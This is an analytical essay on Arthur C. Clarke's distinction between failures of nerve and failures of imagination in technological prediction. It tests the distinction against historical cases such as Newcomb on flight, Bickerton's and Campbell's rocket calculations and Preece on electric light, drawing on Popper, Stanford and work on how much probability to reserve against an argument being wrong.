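# Failures of nerve and failures of imagination: Arthur C. Clarke's account of wrong predictions, tested on AI

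## Clarke's two kinds of failed prediction and his law about elderly scientists

In *Profiles of the Future*, a 1962 book of essays, the British writer Arthur C. Clarke described two kinds of mistaken verdict about technology, which he called "failure of nerve" and "failure of imagination". In both, a competent person declares that something cannot be done, and then somebody does it. In a failure of nerve, the person already has the facts that show the thing can be built but won't accept the conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the person reasons correctly from the known facts but leaves no room for the decisive ones, which are still undiscovered. Clarke discussed these failures in the book's first two chapters, both titled "Hazards of Prophecy". The second also includes a half-joking rule about distinguished, elderly scientists, now called Clarke's First Law.

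Clarke's main cases were aeroplanes, rockets and atomic energy. People have made equally confident statements about artificial intelligence (AI), and many of those statements have since proved right or wrong. Do the mistaken ones fit Clarke's two categories? If so, does knowing the categories help anyone forecast better?

Clarke (1917–2008) is best known for science fiction and for writing the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick, but he also had technical training. According to the Clarke Foundation's biography, *Arthur C Clarke*, he taught radar in the Royal Air Force during the war and took a first-class degree in physics and mathematics in 1948. In a 1945 paper he proposed relaying radio around the world from satellites that orbit in step with the Earth's rotation, so that they seem to stay still in the sky. He also served twice as president of the British Interplanetary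 Society, a club of space-flight enthusiasts. He had therefore taken a side in the quarrel that supplies many of the two chapters' examples, and he admits to enjoying saying "I told you so".

The essays in *Profiles of the Future* first appeared in magazines. Clarke recalled in a 1999 foreword, which Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*, that they began in 1961 as a series for *Playboy*, but this is probably a simplification. The Clarke Foundation dates the start of the writing to 1958, and Kirkus Reviews' June 1962 notice of the book lists *Holiday* and *Horizon* as sources alongside *Playboy*. Clarke later revised the text several times. Arsov's extracts come from the 1999 edition, while the blog Fabius Maximus quotes an older version, abridged and with an editor's insertions, in two posts titled *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke*.

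### Failure of nerve

Clarke thought failure of nerve was the more common of the two. It occurs when a would-be prophet has all the relevant facts and still "cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion". Clarke's best-known example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a person long distances through the air. At about that time, the Wright brothers were fitting an engine to wings, and Clarke says the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

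Clarke gives two explanations, without quite separating them, for why an expert would reject what the facts imply. The first is a lack of courage, a failure he calls "not so much intellectual as moral" and a type of cowardice that everyone shows at some time. The second is that an expert who starts out convinced that a project is impossible tends to pick assumptions that make it so, and correct mathematics cannot repair them. These faults are different, because a brave person can also make a bad assumption. It is also not obvious that someone working from bad assumptions "has the facts" in the sense the definition needs.

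Clarke's remedy is to follow technical extrapolations to their logical conclusion, however fantastic it sounds. He bases this on a strong general thesis that "anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice", whatever the technical difficulties, provided that people desire it greatly enough. This condition makes the thesis very hard to refute, because if nobody builds some theoretically possible machine, a defender can always reply that nobody wanted it enough. Clarke came close to this problem in the 1999 foreword, where he admitted that he had never expected people to reach the Moon and then abandon it, and said that the date of a return depended on politics and economics as much as on technology.

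### Failure of imagination

Clarke calls the second failure "less blameworthy, and more interesting". The prophet has gathered the available facts and put them together correctly, but the "really vital facts are still undiscovered", and the prophet does not allow that such facts might exist. Clarke's example is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Within half a century of Comte's death, astronomers were working out the composition of stars with the spectroscope, an instrument that splits light into its colours.

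Both halves of the definition are needed. Clarke says nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, and Comte is not to blame for failing to foresee it. His mistake was to say that we could "never" learn what stars are made of. Had he written in 1835 that no known method could reveal it, he would have been right. A failure of imagination is therefore the mistake of concluding, from an accurate account of what is unknown now, that it can never be known.

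No one can say in advance which facts are missing. In Clarke's thought experiment, a physicist of about 1890 is told that two lumps of a certain metal, harmless apart, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when somebody brings them together quickly. The physicist would call this nonsense and could explain exactly why, by listing every known source of energy and ruling each one out. The list would not include nuclear fission, which no one knew about yet.

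Clarke also listed inventions and discoveries in two columns. One contains things that, to the best of Clarke's knowledge, nobody foresaw much in advance, such as X-rays, photography, nuclear energy and the chemical analysis of stars. The other contains ideas that people had entertained for hundreds or thousands of years, such as flying machines, spaceships, artificial life, immortality and telepathy. Some of these have since been achieved and some may be impossible. The columns match the two failures fairly well. Flight and space travel, the main subjects of failed nerve, are in the expected column, and Clarke's two leading failures of imagination concern things nobody expected. This makes sense because people can only lose their nerve over a proposal that somebody has already worked out. Most unforeseen discoveries never produced a failed prediction, because nobody had thought of them clearly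 enough to deny them.

As training, Clarke recommends imagining oneself in 1900 and asking how much of today's technology would have been incomprehensible, not just surprising, to the best scientists of the time. Leonardo da Vinci could have understood how a helicopter works, but not a nuclear reactor, because the ideas behind reactors did not exist in his time.

Both categories cover people who expected too little. Clarke says much less about people who expect too much. He remarks that "too much imagination is much rarer than too little", and that those who have it meet frustration and failure unless they have the sense to write about their ideas and leave the building to others. His main example is Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer but could not finish it because engineers of the day could not make parts precise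 enough. Clarke does not really count this as an error, since Babbage's misfortune "lay in being born a hundred years too soon". Clarke gives no count to support the claim that too much imagination is rarer, and his method could hardly have produced one, because the chapters collect cases in which experts wrongly said no rather than the less interesting cases in which they were right to.

### The First Law

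Clarke states his law just after his second example of failed imagination, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom but mocked the idea of drawing useful energy from it. The law reads, "When a distinguished but elderly scientist states that something is possible ..."

Clarke then defines "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, and says that in other disciplines "senile decay is sometimes postponed to the forties". He adds that scientists over fifty are good for nothing but board meetings. The definition is a joke, and it includes Clarke himself, who had a degree in physics and mathematics and was forty-four when the book came out. Taken literally, it would make nearly every distinguished physicist elderly, so the word would add almost nothing to the law. Clarke cites no figures on whether scientists get worse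 at judging what is impossible as they age.

Clarke attributes these errors more to expertise than to age: "Too great a burden of knowledge can clog the wheels of imagination." The acknowledged master of a field knows in detail why every existing approach fails, and so finds it hardest to believe in one that does not exist yet. This plausibly explains Rutherford's mistake. It fits failures of nerve less well, because Clarke himself attributes those to the critic's lack of courage or poor understanding of the subject. His explanation therefore covers only some of the cases under his law, which applies to any scientist's verdict of "impossible".

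One working example disproves a scientist's claim that something is impossible, but no amount of waiting disproves a claim that something is possible if the claim gives no date. Mistaken claims of possibility therefore mostly go unnoticed, which would make the law look true even if scientists were equally bad at both kinds of claim.

According to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Clarke's Laws*, the 1962 book called the rule simply "Clarke's Law". In the same chapter, Clarke wrote that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them into the impossible, and the French translation made this a second law. The third and most famous, "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", appeared in a letter to the journal *Science* in January 1968, about UFOs. In a footnote to the 1973 revision, Clarke acknowledged the second law and added the third.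 In the 1999 foreword, he changed "he" to "(s)he" in the First Law.

Isaac Asimov, another science fiction writer with scientific training, proposed an exception to Clarke's law in 1977. He wrote that when the lay public rallies fervently around an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. The exception addresses a gap in Clarke's law, which does not distinguish between a scientist who rejects moon rockets and one who rejects perpetual motion.

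### Kinds of claim, and some terms for AI

Clarke limited the subject of the book in two ways. He writes in the introduction, "My only concern is with what, not with when," and he restricts the book, with a few exceptions, to technology, leaving aside the society that people will build on it. His two kinds of failure were therefore devised for predictions about what will be technologically possible, but people also predict when a technology will arrive and how it will change society.

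An impossibility claim is a statement that something cannot be done at all, such as "no aeroplane can cross the Atlantic". A date claim is about when something will or will not happen, such as "no aeroplane will cross the Atlantic before 1950". A use claim is about what people will do with a technology or what effects it will have, such as "only the rich will fly across the Atlantic". The wording does not always show which kind of claim a speaker is making. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, told a Senate committee that an accurate intercontinental rocket was "impossible for many years", which is a date claim even though it uses the word "impossible".

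Clarke did not keep to these limits either. In a talk around 1970 about life in 2001, he told the story of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who said that Americans might need the telephone but that Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a "failure of imagination", but it does not fit the definition in his book. The engineer was wrong about whether Britain needed the telephone. He did not deny that telephones worked, and his mistake did not depend on any undiscovered fact of physics.

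Claims about how a technology will be used are also the hardest to mark right or wrong. In *The Shape of the Future*, a review of Clarke's book for the Harvard student newspaper, the future novelist Michael Crichton praised it for avoiding the timidity of most recent predictions. But he thought Clarke had overrated satellites for live television, since nobody in New York would stay up until three in the morning to watch an event from the Tokyo Olympics. In 1964 the satellite Syncom 3 did carry the Tokyo Games to the United States. That settled whether it could be done, and roughly when, but not how much live pictures were worth to viewers who could watch a recording at breakfast.

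A forecast is an underestimate if it predicts less than what happened, or a later date, and an overestimate if it predicts more, or an earlier date. Clarke made both errors. In a novel he wrote in 1947, he put the first landing of people on the Moon in 1978, nine years too late. In his talk about 2001, he predicted that "ultra-intelligent machines" would probably exist by that year, which was too early.

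A resolved forecast is one whose outcome is known, so it can be scored. Scoring works best when the forecaster gave a probability, which Clarke's experts almost never did. A superforecaster is someone with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, mostly on world events such as elections and wars. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems. Many forecasting questions about AI are based on benchmarks because the scores are easy to check. Trend extrapolation means extending a measured curve, such as a series of benchmark scores, into the future. It is the closest modern counterpart to Clarke's advice to follow the technical facts wherever they lead.

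Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is defined by the AI's effects rather than how it works, so anyone who predicts when it will arrive is also predicting how quickly firms, governments and the public will adopt it.

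## How to tell the two kinds of failure apart

Clarke defined his two failures partly by the expert's state of mind, a lack of courage in one and a refusal to allow for unknown facts in the other. Outsiders cannot check either of these, and they tend to guess at them once they know who turned out to be right. Most of Clarke's meaning survives in four questions about the claim itself and about what was in print when the speaker made it:

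1. Was the claim about possibility, date or use? Only a mistaken impossibility claim can be a failure of nerve or of imagination.
2. Which premises carried the claim, and which of them were false?
3. Had anyone already published the facts that refute the claim? If so, it is a failure of nerve.
4. If nobody had, did the speaker allow that such facts might exist? If not, it is a failure of imagination. If so, it is neither.

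The "neither" category includes claims that were true, claims about dates or use (however wrong), all overestimates, and careful statements such as "no known method can do this", which a later discovery does not contradict.

Even deciding whether a prediction is about possibility, date or use takes some judgement. In the extracts that Arsov reproduces, Clarke quotes a 1924 review in *Nature* of a book by the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth. The reviewer said only that one could not rule out Oberth's scheme coming true before the human race died out. Read literally, this means that space travel is possible and sets a very late limit on the date, but it could also be a polite way of calling the idea impossible.

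Finding the premises often means finding the ones the speaker left out. In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton declared a shot at the Moon "basically impossible". He calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he could name, supplies fewer than 1,500. His conclusion also assumes that no usable fuel holds more energy than nitroglycerine and that the fuel must leave the Earth along with the cargo. He stated neither assumption, and both are false. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more energy by weight, as the rocket pioneers had already pointed out, and a rocket can burn its fuel close to the ground. Bickerton's claim is therefore a failure of nerve.

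"Published" stands in for Clarke's own condition, that the prophet has been given the facts. Clarke says that the work of the Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was almost unknown outside Russia in the 1920s, so a lenient judge might excuse a professor who had never seen it, even though it was in print. Going by what was in print is cruder than Clarke's condition, but two people can check it. It also means that an expert who has all the facts and makes an arithmetic mistake commits a "failure of nerve" without any lack of courage. The test is harder to apply to AI, because a larger system built by a published method may do things that nobody knew the method could do.

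The order of the questions matters too. Simon Newcomb, the astronomer who argued against flight, allowed that some wholly new discovery might make it practical. That would have cleared him of a failure of imagination, but by Clarke's account the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print, so his mistake was a failure of nerve.

### Why nobody can list the missing facts

Clarke wrote that scientific breakthroughs "can never be anticipated", but he didn't argue for it. The philosopher Karl Popper had published an argument five years earlier, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course, which he associated above all with Marxism. The blogger naimisha_forest summarizes the argument in *Can we predict the future course of history?* Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly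 influences human history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction, and that historicism therefore fails.

The argument depends on the premise about the growth of knowledge, which Popper found convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had already understood how the internet would work, that knowledge would not have been a future discovery. Popper also said he had a formal proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

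A good objection appears in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. Popper in effect defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now. It follows that we don't have it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. A professor who tells a class that it will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers they don't know, has not shown that there are any such questions. The article also mentions a weaker reply, that people can foresee a discovery in outline without being able to make it. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television with no idea how to build a set. (Clarke, as it happens, put television in his column of things that nobody foresaw far in advance.)

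Both points seem right, but they leave a more modest version of Popper's result that is still useful here. Unless a law of nature forbids the thing, a person who says "never" is predicting that nobody will ever discover a way to do it. That is a prediction about the growth of knowledge, and Popper's argument is a reason to think that no scientific method could produce it. The same applies to the opposite prediction, that somebody is bound to find a way. The argument gives no probability to either.

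According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can turn these into unconditional predictions of eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Both distinctions help sort the premises of a claim that something is impossible. "With present engines, no machine can lift its own weight" is conditional, and a better engine does not refute it. "Engines have always been too heavy" describes a trend. The conservation of energy is a law, and a claim that actually rests on it deserves far more trust.

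Kyle Stanford, an American philosopher of science, draws a similar warning from the historical record. Scientists often use eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. Clarke's imaginary physicist of 1890 reasons this way when he rules out every known source of energy. Such an inference is reliable only if the list of competitors is complete, and Stanford's evidence is that scientists' lists have usually been too short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes his argument that, in field after field, scientists could think of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence well, and later work turned up radically different theories that the old evidence supported just as well. Mechanics went through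 this from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present. The earlier scientists had never thought of the later theories, and Stanford infers that we are probably in the same position now.

Stanford concedes that history offers only fallible evidence for this. Chakravartty (2016) compares his case with the older "pessimistic induction", the argument that today's theories are probably false because so many successful past ones were, and contends that a good answer to the older argument would also answer Stanford's. In 1993, before Stanford made his case, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher addressed a related worry, that an unknown rival might make exactly the same predictions as an accepted theory. Kitcher proposed waiting until somebody produces the rival and then judging whether it is serious enough to shake our confidence. That policy is sensible for deciding what to believe today,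 but it doesn't justify saying "never", which is a claim about every theory that anyone will ever produce.

Stanford's problem also differs somewhat from Clarke's. It concerns theories that fit the evidence scientists already have, whereas a new experimental finding, the fission of uranium, proved Rutherford wrong. A new theory can also rule out things the old one allowed. Newton's mechanics sets no upper limit on speed, but Einstein's relativity does. The history of science gives us good reason to think that our list of theories is incomplete, but much weaker reason to think that any particular thing our theories forbid will turn out to be possible.

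How incomplete the list is likely to be depends on how hard people have looked. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, answers Stanford with a formula for this. Let p be the share of theories of some type that have no equally well-supported rival, and let s be the chance that scientists would have found a rival if there was one. If they have found none, then

P(no rival exists) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1)).

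In Dellsén's example, p is only 0.2 but s is 0.9, and the probability that no rival exists is about 0.71. If s were 0.1, it would be about 0.22, so the failure to find a rival would be almost no evidence that none exists. Dellsén doesn't think anyone can calculate s, but he names four things that affect it: how foreign the subject is to everyday thinking, how willing the scientists are to consider alternatives, how many and how skilled they are, and how long they have been looking.

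The same reasoning should hold for undiscovered methods of building something. "It can't be done" is more credible if thousands of engineers have tried for a century than if a dozen people have thought about it for a year. The thoroughness of the search also matters for blame, which Clarke thought lighter for failures of imagination. Sample, in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, proposes treating unconceived alternatives as a question of the duties that come with a scientist's role. On that view, an expert who could not have found the missing fact might still have had a duty to say how thorough the search had been.

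### How much probability to leave over

An expert's "impossible" is the conclusion of an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave this point a simple form. They were writing about tiny estimated risks of catastrophe, but they note that reports often call an event completely impossible, and that this means only that it is impossible if the argument holds. Let T be the event that somebody builds the technology, and let A be the statement that the argument against T is sound. P(T | A) means the probability of T supposing that A is true. Then

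P(T) = P(T | A) × P(A) + P(T | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument is 95% likely to be sound (the numbers here are invented). If it is sound, T has no chance. If it is unsound, T has a 30% chance, because the technology could still fail for reasons the expert never mentioned. Then P(T) = 0 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The expert's tone is not part of this sum. Confidence can matter if confident experts make sounder arguments, but that effect should be counted in the 95%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. That is an extreme figure, because nobody can be that sure that a long chain of physical reasoning contains no mistake.

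Clarke's two failures are two ways the argument can be unsound, so the 5% chance that it is unsound can be split between them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the expert has misread published facts, which is a failure of nerve, and a 3% chance that some undiscovered fact defeats the argument, which is a failure of imagination if the expert has ruled such facts out. Suppose also that T has a 45% chance if the expert has misread the facts and a 20% chance if an undiscovered fact defeats the argument. The two failures then contribute 0.9% and 0.6%, which still add up to 1.5%. If an independent reviewer checks the published facts with a method that would catch nine in ten misreadings, and finds nothing wrong, the 0.9% falls to about 0.1%. The 0.6% hardly changes, because the reviewer doesn't know the undiscovered facts either.

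Ord and colleagues divide unsound arguments differently, into those with a faulty theory, a faulty model or a faulty calculation. Calculation errors belong with misread known facts, but faulty models and theories are harder to classify. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how fast it loses heat. He left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. They point out that someone who left it out today would only have a faulty model. The same omission can therefore be either kind of failure depending on when it was made, which is why the four-question rule needs the date of publication.

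Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do, and they treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious error. Simple slips are more common: hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations. Judging by these figures, a 5% chance that an expert's argument is unsound is probably too high an estimate for a short, carefully reviewed calculation and much too low for an offhand remark to a reporter.

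They also describe a case showing that an unsound argument can still reach the right conclusion. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, relied on the fact that the Earth and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still negligible, at less than one in a trillion per year.

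The formula alone does not support the First Law's "very probably wrong", which needs evidence about how experts' verdicts of impossibility have turned out. If T has no chance when the argument is sound, then P(T) can exceed one half only if the argument is more likely than not to be unsound and T is more likely than not when it is unsound. If T has only a 30% chance when the argument is unsound, as above, P(T) cannot exceed 30%, however bad the expert's argument. The formula also applies to claims that a technology is certain to arrive, where any doubt about the argument can only lower the probability.

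Ord and colleagues accept that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work would bring the leftover probability to zero, but they say independent arguments shrink it. A second argument that relies on different premises can still hold if the first one fails. Agreement between two experts who share a false premise adds very little.

### Rao's two-by-two

Outside philosophy, the consultant and essayist Venkatesh Rao uses Clarke's terms more loosely. His 2017 newsletter *Good Forecasting Takes Strong Nerves* sorts forecasters into four types by whether their nerves and imagination are weak or strong. He argues that only those with both strong nerves and strong imagination succeed. Rao thinks the most common failure combines strong imagination with weak nerves, and he finds it most often on the political left. In his view, the right tends to have nerve without imagination, and libertarians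 tend to lack both, at least about the big picture. He offers these as impressions from experience and gives no data.

Rao uses the two terms differently from Clarke. In his usage, a failure of imagination is a thin picture of the future, often one that extends a trend in a favourite abstraction such as "markets". A failure of nerve is a picture full of clever detail whose people are cartoon heroes and villains, because the forecaster would rather not think about sharing the future with real people. Roughly, we need imagination to deal with nature and nerve to deal with other people, so Newcomb's mistake about wings would not be a failure of nerve by his definition.

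Rao also classifies forecasters, while Clarke mostly classified their predictions, so in Rao's scheme one person can have both weaknesses. He advises forecasters to include a wider range of people in their forecasts. Someone imagining a world of decentralised networks, for example, should assume that about 90% of users will follow the herd, 9% will show a little independence and only 1% will behave as enthusiasts hope. This is good advice for claims about how people will use a technology, where Clarke's categories are little help, but it would not have helped Bickerton.

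### Five tests of a useful classification

Any way of sorting mistaken predictions should cover every case and put each in only one class. Two judges working separately should sort the cases the same way, and people should be able to apply the method before they know the outcome. The classes should also call for different remedies.

The four-question rule covers every case only because it allows the answer "neither." If most errors about a technology concern dates or uses, the rule will put most of them in that group and be of little use. A claim can also fit both classes if it has two false premises, one that published facts already refute and another that only a later discovery refutes. Under the rule, this is a failure of nerve because the published facts were enough to defeat the claim. This keeps the classes separate but hides the second mistake.

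To test agreement, one would give two people the same list of claims and compare their answers. The raw score can overstate how consistently they apply the distinction, because some answers will match by chance. If two-thirds of the cases are failures of nerve and the rest are failures of imagination, two judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 5/9 of the cases, or about 56%. Agreement on 80% would then be only a little more than half of the possible improvement over guessing. The judges would probably differ most over which premise the claim depended on and over what counts as published.

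The rule is harder to apply before the outcome is known, because there is no refuting fact to look up. A judge can still say whether the claim is that something is impossible, list its premises, check them against published work, and see whether the speaker allowed for the unknown. This gives an estimate of the risk of each kind of failure, like the 2% and 3% above, rather than a verdict.

The two failures have different remedies. The remedy for misreading known facts is to have specialists in the right subject challenge the premises one at a time. Ord and colleagues suggest a "red team" of devil's advocates that exchanges criticism with the team making the assessment. This helps much less when the relevant facts are undiscovered. In that case, the expert does better to say "no known method", reserve some probability for an undiscovered one, and name the kind of finding that would change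 the answer. Rutherford, for example, could have said in the 1930s that atomic power would need a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start, and that nobody yet knew of one.

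## Do Clarke's own historical examples fit his definitions?

Simon Newcomb, Clarke's model case of a failure of nerve, ruled out flight only with known materials, machines and forces. Clarke notes that Newcomb thought a new discovery might change the answer, and that the discovery he had in mind was a way to neutralise gravity.

One of Newcomb's main arguments was that flying gets harder with size, because doubling every dimension of a machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. The geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can stay up by going faster, and engineers knew this long before 1903. Clarke adds that the basic facts of aeronautics were in the writings of George Cayley, John Stringfellow and Octave Chanute. This is fair for the principle of a fixed wing that an engine pushes through the air, but too generous about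 the details. In 1901 the Wright brothers found that the published figures for lift misled them, and they built a small wind tunnel to measure their own. A well-read critic in 1903 could therefore have shown that Newcomb's argument failed, but not how to build an aeroplane. The four-question rule requires published facts that refute "the claim", but doesn't specify whether they must show how to build the machine or only refute the argument against it. If refuting the argument is enough, Newcomb's mistake is a failure of nerve.

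Newcomb's next prediction is a clearer example. After the Wrights flew, he conceded that flying machines might be marginally possible but thought they could not possibly carry a passenger as well as a pilot. The Wrights took up a passenger in 1908, the year before Newcomb died.

Another astronomer, William Pickering, reasoned that the power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, then 100 miles an hour takes 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower. He concluded that "with our present devices" aeroplanes had no hope of racing trains or cars. That was reasonable for the devices of his time, but he went wrong when he dropped the qualification and called the idea of large aeroplanes carrying crowds across the Atlantic "wholly visionary".

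### Bickerton's sum

Professor Bickerton's 1926 case against a shot at the Moon uses a correct figure for the energy needed to escape the Earth. Escape takes a speed of about 7 miles, or 11,265 metres, a second. At that speed, one kilogram has a kinetic energy of ½ × 11,265², or about 63.5 million joules. That is about 63,500 joules per gram, or Bickerton's 15,180 calories at 4.18 joules to the calorie. Nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500 calories per gram, only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape the Earth.

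Of the two false assumptions behind this calculation, the decisive one is that the fuel must carry its own full mass away from the Earth. Kerosene with liquid oxygen, the better fuel, releases roughly 2,300 calories per gram of mixture, only about 15% of the 15,180 required. No chemical fuel releases enough, so a better fuel would not have made the project feasible by this calculation.

The decisive error is the assumption that the fuel has to escape too. Fuel burned near the Earth hands over part of its energy to the much smaller mass that goes on. Clarke says this means at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload. Ten to one is a lower limit, because it supposes that all the energy ends up in the payload. A rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backwards, and the exhaust takes energy with it. The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, allows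 for this:

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass left when the fuel has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation follows from conservation of momentum. Fuel burned early has to push the remaining fuel as well as the payload, while the last of it has very little mass to push.

If all of nitroglycerine's 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at about 3,540 metres a second. To reach 11,265 metres a second, the rocket's starting mass must be e^(11,265/3,540), or about 24, times its final mass, so each gram that escapes needs 23 grams of nitroglycerine. Those 23 grams release 34,500 calories, of which 15,180, or 44%, go into the escaping gram.

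Real engines do worse. With kerosene and oxygen and an exhaust speed of about 3,000 metres a second, the ratio is about 43, before allowing for air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. The mass that is left must include the tanks and engines, and nobody can build those light enough to leave room for cargo. Rocket designers solve this by dropping empty stages on the way up. Two stages that each supply half the speed need a ratio of only about 6.5 each. The Soviet probe Lunik II reached the Moon in 1959 with a payload of half a ton, after burning several hundred tons of kerosene and oxygen. The energy needed made the trip expensive, not impossible as Bickerton had thought.

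Bickerton may have been discussing a cannon. An editor's note in the abridged text of Clarke's chapter says he was, and his words "shooting" and "projectile" suit that reading. His calculation fails for a cannon too, because the shell doesn't carry its explosive with it. But no ordinary gun comes close to firing a shell at seven miles a second, because the gas behind the shell can expand only so fast. If Bickerton meant only guns, his conclusion was defensible, though his argument was bad.

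### A million tons for each pound

In January 1941 J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, calculated in the *Philosophical Magazine* that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke, writing around 1960, put the right figure at very roughly one ton per pound. Apollo 11 needed less than a third of a ton per pound, counting only the capsule that came home as payload.

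Clarke says that Campbell's mathematics was impeccable but his assumptions were hopeless. Campbell chose a wasteful route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity at low altitude. Two such choices could produce a millionfold error because, under the rocket equation, the mass ratio grows exponentially with the speed the rocket has to supply. A ton per pound is a ratio of 2,000, which has a natural logarithm of 7.6. A million tons per pound is a ratio of two billion, which has a natural logarithm of 21.4. If we ignore the weight of tanks and engines, overstating the total speed needed by a factor of 2.8 was enough to produce the error. Robert Goddard's paper on reaching extreme altitudes, which the Smithsonian Institution had issued two decades earlier, would have corrected Campbell's assumptions.

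Campbell's conclusion was milder than his calculation. He remarked that negative predictions are always dangerous, and said only that it was "over-optimistic" to think a flight to the Moon less remote than television had been a century before. Taken literally, this is a claim about when the flight would happen, which is neither of Clarke's failures. His calculation implies that it would never happen, since nobody was ever going to build a million-ton rocket to carry a pound. Two careful judges could easily disagree about whether to mark the conclusion or the calculation.

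### Preece and the electric light

In a lecture in early 1879, William Preece, the electrician of the British Post Office, dismissed the "subdivision" of the electric light as an *ignis fatuus*, a will-o'-the-wisp. Subdivision meant sharing the current from one generator among many small lamps. Most electric lights then were arc lamps, which were far too bright for a living room. Clarke tells this story together with that of a parliamentary committee, but the two were separate. UK Parliament's *Lighting by Electricity* records that the Commons appointed the committee on 28 March 1879 to decide whether towns and gas companies should have powers to supply electric light, not whether Thomas Edison's lamp would work.

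The difficulty Preece saw was real for the lamps he knew. If n lamps, each with resistance R, are connected side by side to a generator, and the generator and wires have a combined resistance r, the lamps receive a share R / (R + n × r) of the power. The rest heats the generator and wires. With 100 lamps and an r of 0.1 ohm (invented figures), lamps of 1 ohm receive about 9% of the power, and lamps of 100 ohms receive about 91%. Subdivision therefore works well with high-resistance lamps, though it looked hopeless with low-resistance ones, and Ohm's law, then fifty years old, is enough to show this.

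Edison had understood the point by November 1877, according to the Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System*, which traces his idea to his grasp of basic electrical laws. The American inventors William Sawyer and Albon Man had patented a system of lamps in parallel in June 1878, according to van der Kooij's history of the electric light. The English chemist Joseph Swan showed a lamp in Newcastle that December, but its thick carbon rod had low resistance and drew too much current. Nobody had yet made a long-lasting lamp with high resistance. Edison's carbonised thread first burned for more than forty hours in October 1879, several months after the lecture.

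Preece's case therefore resembles Newcomb's. Published laws were enough to refute Preece's argument, although they did not prove that anyone could make the lamp. The physicist John Tyndall handled the same uncertainty better. In January 1879 he told an audience that he knew how intricate the practical problem was, and that he would rather see it in Edison's hands than in his own.

### Cowardice or a mistake in physics

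Clarke thought the failing in such cases was more moral than intellectual. Yet Newcomb, Bickerton, Campbell and Preece each made a technical mistake that a better-informed colleague could have pointed out, and nothing Clarke quotes from them suggests that they found the right answer and refused to accept it. He says himself that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics. Clarke's other explanation, that people already convinced a thing is impossible choose assumptions to match, has a little more support, because Campbell's two bad assumptions both counted against the rocket. But Clarke was collecting mistaken verdicts of "impossible", so the errors he found were bound to make things look impossible.

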